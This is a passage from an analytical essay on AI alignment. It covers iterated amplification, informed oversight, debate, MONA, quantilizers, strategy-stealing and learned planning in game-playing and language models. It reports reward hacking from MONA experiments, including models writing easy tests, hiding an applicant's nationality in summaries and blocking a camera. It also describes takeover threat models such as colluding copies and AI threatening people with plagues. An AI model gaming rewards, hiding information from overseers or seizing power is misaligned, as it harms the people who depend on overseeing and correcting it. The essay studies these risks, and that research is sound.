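He thought the workers would be in even more danger if the bureaucracy searched for whatever they approved of, because a process much smarter than them would probably find ways to manipulate them into giving high marks.

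Christiano granted both dangers, but he thought harm comes from specific optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever earns approval, and not just from the fact that nobody sees the whole. In his view, whether amplification can add ability without such pressures depends on whether people can split difficult thinking into parts. He suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and testing them.

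Yudkowsky also doubted that the group could improve indefinitely, because amplification lacks the outside measure of success that Go programs have. Without such a measure, training a new network to copy the results of longer thought can't take the network past the limits of longer thought. Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each could think only briefly.

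Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether short pieces of explicit thought are enough. Yudkowsky later pointed out that people learn to play Go partly by developing intuitions they can't put into words. Someone who could discuss Go but never improve by playing it would lack part of ordinary human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that if an overseer could inspect every step of learning such an intuition and confirm that the steps would add up to a capable and safe system, the alignment problem would already be solved, and developers could use that knowledge to build the system directly.

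This last point seems too strong, because checking a step can require less knowledge than inventing it. A manager may see that a supplier's quote is too high without knowing how to make the part. But Yudkowsky is right that the steps a person can check may leave out the learning that makes a system capable. The bureaucracy could then be safe but uncompetitive, and the careful firm would have to add some learned ability that its overseer can't inspect.

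### X-and-only-X

Yudkowsky's other objection is that a search can add things to the result that people didn't ask for. A developer who wants a program that solves Rubik's Cubes can easily test candidates on thousands of scrambled cubes and reward the ones that solve them in few moves. But the winning program might also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. The tests would never detect this, because the program would still solve every cube.

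The developer wants a program optimised only to solve the cube, but the only thing they can easily measure is whether it solves the cube. To exclude programs that also send the signal, the developer has to think of that possibility first, and there are countless other extras to think of. Yudkowsky saw this as a reason unaligned developers would be faster. They could start searching as soon as they could measure the result they wanted, while careful developers would first have to solve new basic problems. He thought that all such difficulties together could quite plausibly add two years to a project.

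He thought a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would have that person's properties and no others. But an imitation that merely passed every conversational test could also have any property that the tests missed. A system that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent might be safe, but developers would need to know that this was the only difference. Yudkowsky also believed that imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them, so a system able to do it would already be dangerous.

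Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem but that developers couldn't rely on it. His plan had two parts. First, a smarter overseer with access to the system's thinking would notice when the system had chosen an action for its undesirable side effects. Second, adversarial training, verification and transparency tools would have to rule out bad behaviour in other situations. He considered both parts hard, and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

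Informed oversight seems to address the right part of the problem. If the search selected a program for sending phone signals, the search or the program should contain some evidence of that, even though the solved cubes don't. But the overseer has to recognise the evidence. A pattern of memory accesses that sends a signal may look the same as one that stores the positions of the coloured squares, unless the overseer already knows enough about radio to suspect a difference.

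### Whether supervisors learn what planners learn

In December 2022, Christiano discussed these questions with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour described a planner whose supervisors can judge the effects of its plans up to a day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that cause harm within a day. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan whose harm will appear much later. The supervisors approve the plan because they can't foresee the harm, and people are eventually hurt.

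Christiano said the story leaves out how the planner gained its new ability. The planner might have learned to reason deductively, or learned a planning method on short problems that also worked on long ones. He asked why, in either case, the supervisor couldn't gain the ability in the same way.

In the simplest version of his scheme, the planner and the supervisor are parts of one network and have access to the same data, including the results of experiments and calculations. The planner is rewarded when people who have the supervisor's help expect its plan to have good effects. The supervisor is rewarded when people, also with its help, judge that it has answered their questions accurately. If the planner learns how customers react to a price cut, the supervisor can use the part of the network that learned this to predict what a price cut will do.

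Alfour replied that the planner might learn by acting in the world, for instance by searching the internet for teaching methods, trying ten and finding that only the last one works. Christiano answered that the supervisor would see the same results, and that learning this way would not help the planner seize power without also helping the supervisor understand its plans.

This is a good answer to the claim that planners will naturally outgrow their supervisors. Alfour needed a difference between the two and found none in how they learn about the world, but they are rewarded for different things. Christiano argued that training could always make the supervisor report what the planner implicitly knows, and would prefer another kind of answer only if it scored better. But people decide the score, and they may prefer a familiar falsehood to an unfamiliar truth. The supervisor could then learn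 to say what people expect to hear, even though the truth was elsewhere in the same network. Christiano said he focused most on cases where the planner implicitly understands something and the supervisor fails to use it.

Sharing a network could also lead the supervisor and planner to make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make more similar errors than different people would. It also warns that optimisation will concentrate a system's errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. The sharing that gives Christiano's supervisor access to the planner's knowledge therefore makes the supervisor a less independent check on the planner.

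Alfour then raised a different worry, that the planner might build a successor or gradually become part of a larger system of tools and other AIs whose overall behaviour nobody supervises. Christiano objected that if aligning the planner is hard because it will have to align a successor, someone still has to explain why aligning the successor is hard. He agreed, though, that many copies of a system working together could deliberately take power without any one copy representing that fact internally. Looking inside a single copy wouldn't reveal such a plan, much as questioning one of Yudkowsky's workers wouldn't reveal what the bureaucracy was doing.

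### Tests of splitting up thought

Ought, a research nonprofit, tested whether people can do complex thinking together when each sees only a small part of it, an approach it called factored cognition. In an experiment published in 2020, its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument and judged whether that step was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps.

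The participants could sometimes expose a false claim by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Film reviews are much easier to understand than Hessian-free optimisation, so the result gives some support to Yudkowsky's doubts. However, the experiment tested only one way of dividing the work, and the participants had no trained AI helpers.

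Beth Barnes and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, reported a more specific difficulty the same year. They had studied debates in which a judge heard one person defend a correct answer to a hard question and another defend a wrong one. The judge knew less than either debater. The dishonest debater could give a long argument that contained a mistake, and the honest debater might know that the conclusion was wrong but be unable to find the mistake. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, each step may look 99 per cent likely to be right, and a judge who checks only one will probably find nothing wrong.

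A search for convincing lamp plans could produce such arguments without anyone intending to deceive, just by keeping the ones in which reviewers failed to find a mistake.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules for debate that reduce this problem. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick an estimate that it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator can therefore express doubt about a long argument without finding the mistake. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent.

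That is close to what an overseer needs to keep up with a search without using too many resources. The main assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A claim about next month's lamp sales may rest on several separate pieces of evidence and still hold if any one of them is slightly wrong. A plan found by open-ended search may instead depend on a long chain of steps that all have to be right. It may also come from one of the methods that worried Christiano most, which work but have no argument that a debater could break into smaller parts.

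## Whether parity can be reached without matching the search

If overseers can't follow everything an open-ended search finds, a careful developer can search less and try to make up the loss in other ways. Customers and governments care about results and their cost, so an aligned system could in principle reach parity without copying its rivals' search. Whether this is enough depends partly on how large a loss the developer can survive.

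### How large a handicap developers could bear

Yudkowsky gave the ratio of 20 to 1 in response to a scheme Christiano had described to him. Developers would train a million varied predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would have the honest goal of predicting well. Wherever the predictors disagreed, the developers would check what a real person did and discard those that were wrong. Running a million predictors to get the work of one is a millionfold slowdown, and Yudkowsky didn't think any project could have that much of an advantage over the others. He allowed one exception, in which trustworthy great powers monitored the whole planet for rival projects, but he thought the actual great powers were very different from this.

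Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one almost hopeless. He knew of tricks that might reduce the slowdown, such as representing all the predictors inside one model, but he had already become pessimistic about that approach.

Suppose again that the values of lamp plans follow a bell curve, and that the careless firm takes the best of ten million, which is about 5.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan. If the careful firm searches a tenth as fast, it can consider a million plans in the same time, and its best will be about 4.9 standard deviations better than typical. At a twentieth of the speed, its best will be about 4.7. At a millionth, it can consider only ten plans, and its best will be about 1.5. The careful firm could instead wait until it had considered all ten million. If the careless search takes a day, this would take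 20 days at a twentieth of the speed and about 2,700 years at a millionth.

On these assumptions, a tenfold slowdown looks survivable. Christiano's harsher judgement makes more sense if AI does most of a firm's work, because the careful firm would then pay ten times as much for nearly everything it does. He was less strict about small gaps. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said it wouldn't necessarily be damning to learn that no method can turn every AI into an equally capable aligned one, and he would want to know how large the gap was.

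Delay is another way to measure the handicap. Yudkowsky guessed that the extra difficulties of alignment could add two years to a project. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the leaders' work. Two years is longer than either lead. Developers have so far accepted much shorter delays. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

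If Dai is right that complicated human values are harder to secure than simple goals, the handicap will also return with each redesign. A developer who has caught up will have to do so again, and in the meantime must defend the AI's human controller from attackers.

### More compute, more copies or a head start

A developer with more compute than its rivals can give up some of it for safety and still keep up. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in AI capability requires multiplying the compute, so giving up a large share of it sets a developer back less than one might expect. If each step takes ten times as much compute as the last, giving up half sets the developer back about a third of a step, and a 20-to-1 handicap sets it back 1.3 steps.

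A head start may also last longer than it seems. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to meet less wind. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that have already worked and read the leaders' research. If American developers held back each new model for another six months, their followers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The American developers could use that time for testing without losing six full months of their lead.

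All of this helps whichever developer is ahead, and that may be a careless one. A careless firm with twice as many computers as a careful one can search more widely and also copy whatever the careful firm has learned. Extra resources can therefore offset the competitive disadvantage of alignment only if the developers who care about alignment already have those resources.

Running more copies of a safe but modest system lets it try more things at once, but the copies may never have the idea that a task requires. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. He was more hopeful about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he thought could do good things. But Christiano's scheme needs many examples of people's work to train on, and nobody could collect enough of them if each took a month. Copies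 trained on one-day examples would be easier to produce, but those are the kind Yudkowsky had doubts about.

### Gaining as much influence without the same thoughts

Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano hopes that people would then decide what happens to at least 99 per cent of the future. His reasoning, which comes from Jessica Taylor, is that if people divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI.

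The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use a similar strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the very long run. The name comes from the theory of games such as Hex, where one player can sometimes take over a strategy that would have worked for the other.

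The careless lamp firm's AI might discover that the company with a secure supply of batteries will dominate the market. The careful firm can also buy batteries, even if its own AI would never have had the idea. It needs an equal share of the market, which it can get without an identical plan.

Starting with most of the resources also gives the careful side decades to improve, even if it is somewhat worse than the AI at gaining influence. Suppose the AI's influence grows by 10 per cent a year and the careful side's by 8 per cent. The AI would need about 250 years to go from 1 per cent of the total to half. If the rates were 20 and 10 per cent, it would need about 53 years.

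Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. Most obviously, alignment may be so difficult that people have no aligned AI as capable as the unaligned one. Even if they have one, its goals may drift as each generation of AI builds the next. People need air, food and a working society, so an AI that needs none of these could threaten them with a plague without facing an equal threat. An unaligned AI can also try to persuade people to adopt its goals, and they have no matching way to persuade it. People also want to live well in the meantime, which uses up resources, and they may refuse to hand decisions to an AI that would make them more competitive.

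In an earlier exchange with Dai about human vulnerability, Christiano had imagined an AI that keeps a group of people in a secure place, gathers resources for them and lets them take as long as they need to decide how to use those resources. Dai replied that an AI can copy itself, check the copies against one another and move to hardware that is harder to attack, but the people cannot. Christiano thought the extra risk would be small and would last only until people could exist as software too.

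Bargaining is another item on Christiano's list, and Dai had given an example of how it can go wrong. Suppose two AIs each control 50 units of resources and consider a coin toss that would give the winner 99 and the loser 1. The first AI values every unit equally, so it is indifferent to the toss. The second values its resources by their logarithm, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The toss would lower its expected value from about 3.9 to about 2.3, so it would give up many of its units to avoid it. If the toss is what happens when talks fail, the first AI can demand a better deal. People probably resemble the second AI, since most would not risk everything they have to double it. Christiano answered that something like a coin toss may happen anyway, because an AI that doesn't mind risk can keep gambling until it has lost everything or can win a war.

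The assumption also leaves open how the careful side finds its strategies. It could run the same procedure as the unaligned AI, but then it would be matching the search. Dai argued that even this wouldn't literally work, because the unaligned AI looks for ways to reach a fixed final goal, and an aligned AI that serves its users' current wishes doesn't have one. Christiano replied that the assumption is that good plans for having a lasting effect can be turned into plans for gaining flexible influence.

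The careful side could instead watch its rivals and copy what works. This needs less search, but the copy comes later, and Dai pointed out that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. The battery plan is easy to copy because anyone can see the other firm buying batteries. But the careful side might not notice a plan that depends on thousands of small, well-timed actions until it had succeeded.

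### Capability from imitating people

A system can also become capable by imitating skilled people, learning the results of searches that people have already carried out over lifetimes and centuries. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that did either would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training would have pushed it strongly towards a good one.

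Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, from Yudkowsky, is that predicting a person well sometimes requires choosing what to think about. The part of the system that makes these choices might realise that controlling the world would help it predict accurately, and try to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices affect nothing else. Believing that they affect the outside world would require a more complicated theory with no evidence in its favour. They accept that a computation might affect the world by accident, for example through a hardware fault, but think this very unlikely to happen even once, because engineers work hard to prevent it.

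Their paper concerns extinction, and an imitator that didn't cause extinction could still lose to its rivals. Imitation would also be an inefficient way to reach a given level of ability if, as Yudkowsky believed, imitating someone is harder than outperforming them. An AI that played Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that scholars couldn't tell the difference would be harder to build than one that could beat him. Likewise, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

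Christiano wanted copies of a person that could make plenty of mistakes but wouldn't search for harmful ways to score well. They could then be much less intelligent than the person without being less aligned. Such copies might be safe, but amplification would have to make up for the ability lost in copying.

Large language models give some evidence about how far imitation can go. Developers first train them to predict text, most of it written by people. This stage is called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. A second stage then uses reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding the model when its code works. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss doesn't depend on the second stage. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, and he compared the loss of several models with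 their scores on the company's version of a general capability index. A Chinese news account, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text and scored ten points more than GPT-4o. o3 predicted text hardly any better than GPT-4o but scored 22 points more because of the stages after pretraining. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from these later stages. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers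 turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A developer who had relied on imitation alone would have fallen well behind in those years.

Much of the models' ability still came from imitation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later stages mostly bring them out. He reports that one model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once its loss had fallen to about 0.76. If he is right, a careful developer may not need to match every kind of reinforcement learning, because a safer kind of training might bring out the same abilities.

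### Feedback on steps instead of outcomes

One safer kind of training would reward a system for steps that look sensible, and never for their eventual results. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it. If *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, training adjusts the action at step *t* to increase

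r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + ...

MONA removes every term after the first and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

r(t) + A(t),

where A(t) is how useful the overseer expects the action to be for what comes later. The system is short-sighted because later rewards never affect how training treats its earlier actions. It can still act on a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step.

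Suppose the lamp planner pays a journalist in the first week and receives glowing reviews in the tenth. Sales then rise, so ordinary training reinforces the payment. MONA scores the payment only on the first week's results and the managers' opinion of it, so the later rise in sales has no effect. The managers won't reward the payment if they see no good reason for it, even if they don't realize it is a bribe, and nothing else in training teaches the planner to make it.

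Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where they knew how a system could cheat. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs got worse, as measured by proper tests. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests separately from the program, and the model got no credit for making its next step easier. The model kept writing useful tests, and its programs were better.

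In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made the reward for the decision depend on nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in a neutral-looking summary and then make a biased decision. Training with MONA didn't reward the model for hiding anything in the summary, because the summary's reward didn't depend on the later decision.

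The third was a simple grid world in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box in the hole. But the agent earned reward for every box, so the ordinary learner blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in more. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In all three settings, MONA earned less of the specified reward but did better at the intended task, without any extra information about the cheating. The tests were small, with two steps or a simple grid, and the researchers chose tricks that take more than one step. MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as a persuasive but false report. It also stops working if the overseer bases approval on how the action turned out, because that lets later results affect earlier actions again.

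The feature that makes MONA safe also reduces its performance. A system trained on outcomes can discover that a strange action works, while a MONA system learns the action only if the overseer can foresee its value. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, commentators at first thought one of the program's most famous moves was a mistake. An overseer with their judgement would have trained the program not to play it. The loss may be small where people foresee well. Judging a step is also often easier than thinking of it, so a MONA system can still do better than its overseers. The loss is greatest where open-ended search is most valuable, in finding plans whose merits nobody recognises in advance.

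A stronger overseer would reduce this disadvantage. Helpers like those in iterated amplification could estimate the later effects of a step, much as AlphaZero's network estimates who will win from a position. AlphaZero learned its estimates from the results of games, but the helpers would have to learn theirs without rating the system's own tricks more highly because of the results those tricks produced.

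### Stopping early and accepting a worse solution

A developer could also run the same search as its rivals but stop it sooner. A commenter on Christiano's prize post suggested, in a discussion of creative insight, that people are safe partly because they search so little. Half-conscious habits of thought guide them towards sensible ideas, and they get tired or give up before searching very far. A person therefore usually finds an acceptable solution or none. An amplified system could use whatever habits people can describe, limit its search in the same way and accept somewhat worse solutions.

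Suppose one lamp plan in a million is harmful but looks better to the managers than any honest plan. The careless firm, searching ten million plans, will find about ten of these and almost certainly choose one. A firm that stops after a thousand plans has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one. But its best plan will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with 5.3 for the best of ten million honest plans.

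Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gives a version of this idea that limits expected harm. Instead of taking the best plan, the system chooses at random from the top fraction *q* of the plans that a safe source, such as an ordinary person, might have produced. The expected harm is then at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of picking one of the source's plans at random. If one in a million of the source's plans is harmful and the system chooses from the best 1 per cent, the chance of choosing a harmful plan is at most one in ten thousand. This limit depends on the source, so if Wentworth is right that most effective plans are harmful, choosing at random from a list of effective plans gives very little protection.

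Dai replied to the commenter that a limited search won't be competitive with an AI that another developer trains by reinforcement learning in a series of increasingly complex virtual worlds. Dai suspected that brute force is too slow to find a creative solution at all, in which case stopping it early would produce no usable solution.

Dai's objection is strong for problems where a solution either works or doesn't. A thousand guesses at a cipher key are worth almost nothing if finding the key takes a billion. The objection is weaker for the lamp firms, whose thousandth plan may already sell plenty of lamps. The careful firm also has to know when to stop searching, and it can't learn this from the managers' marks, which keep rising after the search starts finding harmful plans.

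### Whether a safely weak system can do strong work

Each of these alternatives gives up some ability in exchange for safety, and Yudkowsky doubts that the resulting system can be strong enough to matter. He argued this to Rohin Shah in November 2021, after Shah had summarised Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo. Ngo had suggested that a fairly narrow AI might do alignment research better than people without making long-term plans of its own. Yudkowsky answered that being able to do such powerful work would itself make the AI dangerous. He wrote that wanting a system weak enough to be safe but able to do world-saving tasks is nearly always asking for "nonwet water".

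Like Wentworth, he thought that an AI that only describes plans could still be dangerous. He added that if its plans are too weak to do harm when people carry them out, the AI is practically useless.

Yudkowsky also thought other people were more hopeful because they could picture different things at different moments when they talked about "an AGI that just helps humans." They might imagine it producing complete recipes for microscopic factories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He thought that anyone who described one system doing one task would find that it couldn't be both that powerful and that safe.

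Shah agreed that plans with a very large effect need consequentialist reasoning and that people will build systems that produce them. He was more hopeful because many partial measures raise the level of intelligence at which a system becomes deadly. For example, an AI that only describes its plans can't cause extinction unless a plan is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't see where it leads. Shah thought there was a real chance that such measures would last until AI could do something decisive. He also expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change to real planning. Shah later helped develop MONA, one such partial measure.

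The mathematics that Pachocki describes counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's view. It is very strong intellectual work, and Ngo had listed the Riemann hypothesis among the tasks that might not need a dangerous agent. However, a proof is self-contained, and a person or a program can check it. Pachocki also reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity appeared over the same range of losses as those in mathematics. Developers who wanted only the mathematical abilities got the hacking abilities too, which is close to what Yudkowsky would have predicted.

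### Agreed limits

Parity is easier to reach if the strongest rivals agree to stop advancing their AI at some point. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News describes their proposed limits as flexible.

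Pachocki had suggested measuring such a limit by perplexity, which is equivalent to pretraining loss. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed level until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. He acknowledged that this measure misses progress made outside pretraining, such as improvements in a model's step-by-step reasoning.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but he thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. GPT-4.5 would have reached the limit before o3, although o3 was more capable. A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening its model. His third objection, which matters most for a system meant to work without search, was that developers barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.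 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

A limit on text prediction would therefore restrict the ability that AI gets from imitating people, but not the ability it gets from search by outcomes. This would leave a careful developer who relied mainly on imitation worse off against rivals who relied on search. Kaplan would also measure models' capability after all their training, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A limit on capability after training would constrain a developer who relied on search as tightly as one who relied on imitation.

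Such limits might help even if not every country accepts them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to enforce safety rules on American companies, because he doesn't expect voluntary measures to bind all of them. ChinaTalk estimates that restricting American developers' compute or their use of AI in research would reduce their lead over China but probably not eliminate it.

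## How much of AI capability comes from search

OpenAI's o3 outperformed GPT-4o, which shows that training after pretraining can add a great deal of capability. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from search, whether during training, during use or inside the network. Researchers can measure the contribution of search most cleanly in board games, because they can switch off a finished program's search and see how much worse it plays.

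### Board games with the search switched off

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports Elo ratings for AlphaGo Zero. On the Elo scale, a player 200 points ahead wins about 75 per cent of games. The program reached 5,185 with five seconds of tree search per move. Without search, playing the move to which its network gave the highest probability, it reached 3,055. Taken literally, this gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

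The network alone was still almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors. But the network had learned from tree search. In one three-day training run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. At about 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is roughly 1.6 trillion simulations.

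Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games between human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Imitating people was therefore a poor substitute for search during training, at least in Go.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how well extra training can replace search at test time. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Every network trained with a tree search of 64 nodes, or positions, and was then tested with searches of between 1 and 512 nodes. On a 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute, until the search was down to a single node and the program no longer looked ahead.

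Replacing a 225-node search would take about 100 times as much training, because 225 is 15 × 15 and each factor of 15 in search takes about a factor of 10 in training to replace. If the original training used as much compute as a million of these searches, the extra training would use as much as another 99 million, so the developer would save compute overall only after roughly 100 million moves. This could suit a careful firm that expects to use its system constantly. But the extra training also uses the 64-node search, so the firm would be moving its searching from deployment to training, when overseers have more time to inspect the results.

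Jones also found that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Christiano pointed out to Jones that the odds are the same in a contest where players draw random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2,000 numbers and the other draws 1,000, each of the 3,000 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Success in Hex may therefore depend on considering more candidates, as in the lamp firms' contest, though Jones acknowledged that the matching odds could be a coincidence.

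In chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same approach. Each program played in three ways, with these ratings:

| Program | Plays the move its network suggests | Rates the position after each legal move and picks the best | Uses tree search with 400 simulations |
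|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela without tree search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with tree search. The two programs differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a better network can make up for a rival's search. Leela also gained 440 points from adding tree search, nearly as much as AlphaZero did, so a rival with an equally good network could still pull ahead by searching.

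Ruoss and colleagues then tried to train a network on the results of search so that it could play without searching. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, to rate the legal moves in positions from ten million human games. This produced 15.3 billion ratings, which would have taken 8,864 days to compute one after another. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the ratings.

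The network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It can't have done this by memory, since almost every new game includes positions that were not in its training data. Its rating was only 2,299 against other programs on the site. It also rated 2,299 in the tournament, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data.

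The player still did some consequentialist search, though over a very small set of candidates fixed by the rules. It rated every legal move, usually about 30, and chose the one most likely to win. It also had trouble finishing games it had almost won, because many moves looked equally certain to win. In those positions, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the best moves.

### Look-ahead inside the network

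A network may still look ahead after a developer switches off the search code around it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without its tree search. They collected 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version couldn't. A simple program could use the network's internal activity to predict the move Leela's side should make after the opponent's reply. It was right 92 per cent of the time in positions where Leela found a single best line of play.

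To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues replaced its activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Doing this for the square where the later move would land had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The effect was much smaller for even the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. This comparison leaves out the square where the first move would land and the one the researchers had altered to create the different position.

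The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so the result doesn't show how often the network uses it. Following one line of play is also more limited than a search that compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, depending on the position. But the network doesn't always play the good moves it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes cases in which its learned preferences override them.

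Planning has also appeared in an agent built without a search procedure or a model of its world. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's internal activity where it would later push each box. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

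The agent changed its routes while it was computing. In one example, it began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. It also extended several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent's actions by altering these internal plans.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) located much of this planning in a similar agent. The researchers found 59 channels, or grids of internal numbers, that stored future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. When the researchers made the connections that extend a route 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a puzzle on a 40×40 board, though it had trained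 only on 10×10 boards.

Language models can also plan a little. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) found planning circuits in small open models, following earlier work on a commercial model. It also cites a claim, from research on how models plan rhymes, that this kind of planning emerges as models grow. This supports Arbital's point that training by imitation doesn't reliably avoid planning.

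The known examples are small. The Sokoban agent has only nine layers of computation to choose each move, and it can plan only steps and pushes on a grid. The studies are encouraging for overseers because researchers could read the plans and change them. But the researchers knew in advance what a plan in chess or Sokoban should look like, while the managers of the lamp firm would have to recognise a plan whose parts they had never thought of.

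### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by rewarding a pretrained language model almost entirely for results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover this work, says that DeepSeek gave the model no human examples of reasoning to copy. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. The model became good at reasoning, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

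DeepSeek therefore began training its finished model, R1, on thousands of readable examples. R1 then went through two stages of reinforcement learning, separated by a stage of imitation on about 800,000 selected samples. According to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, at the first attempt.

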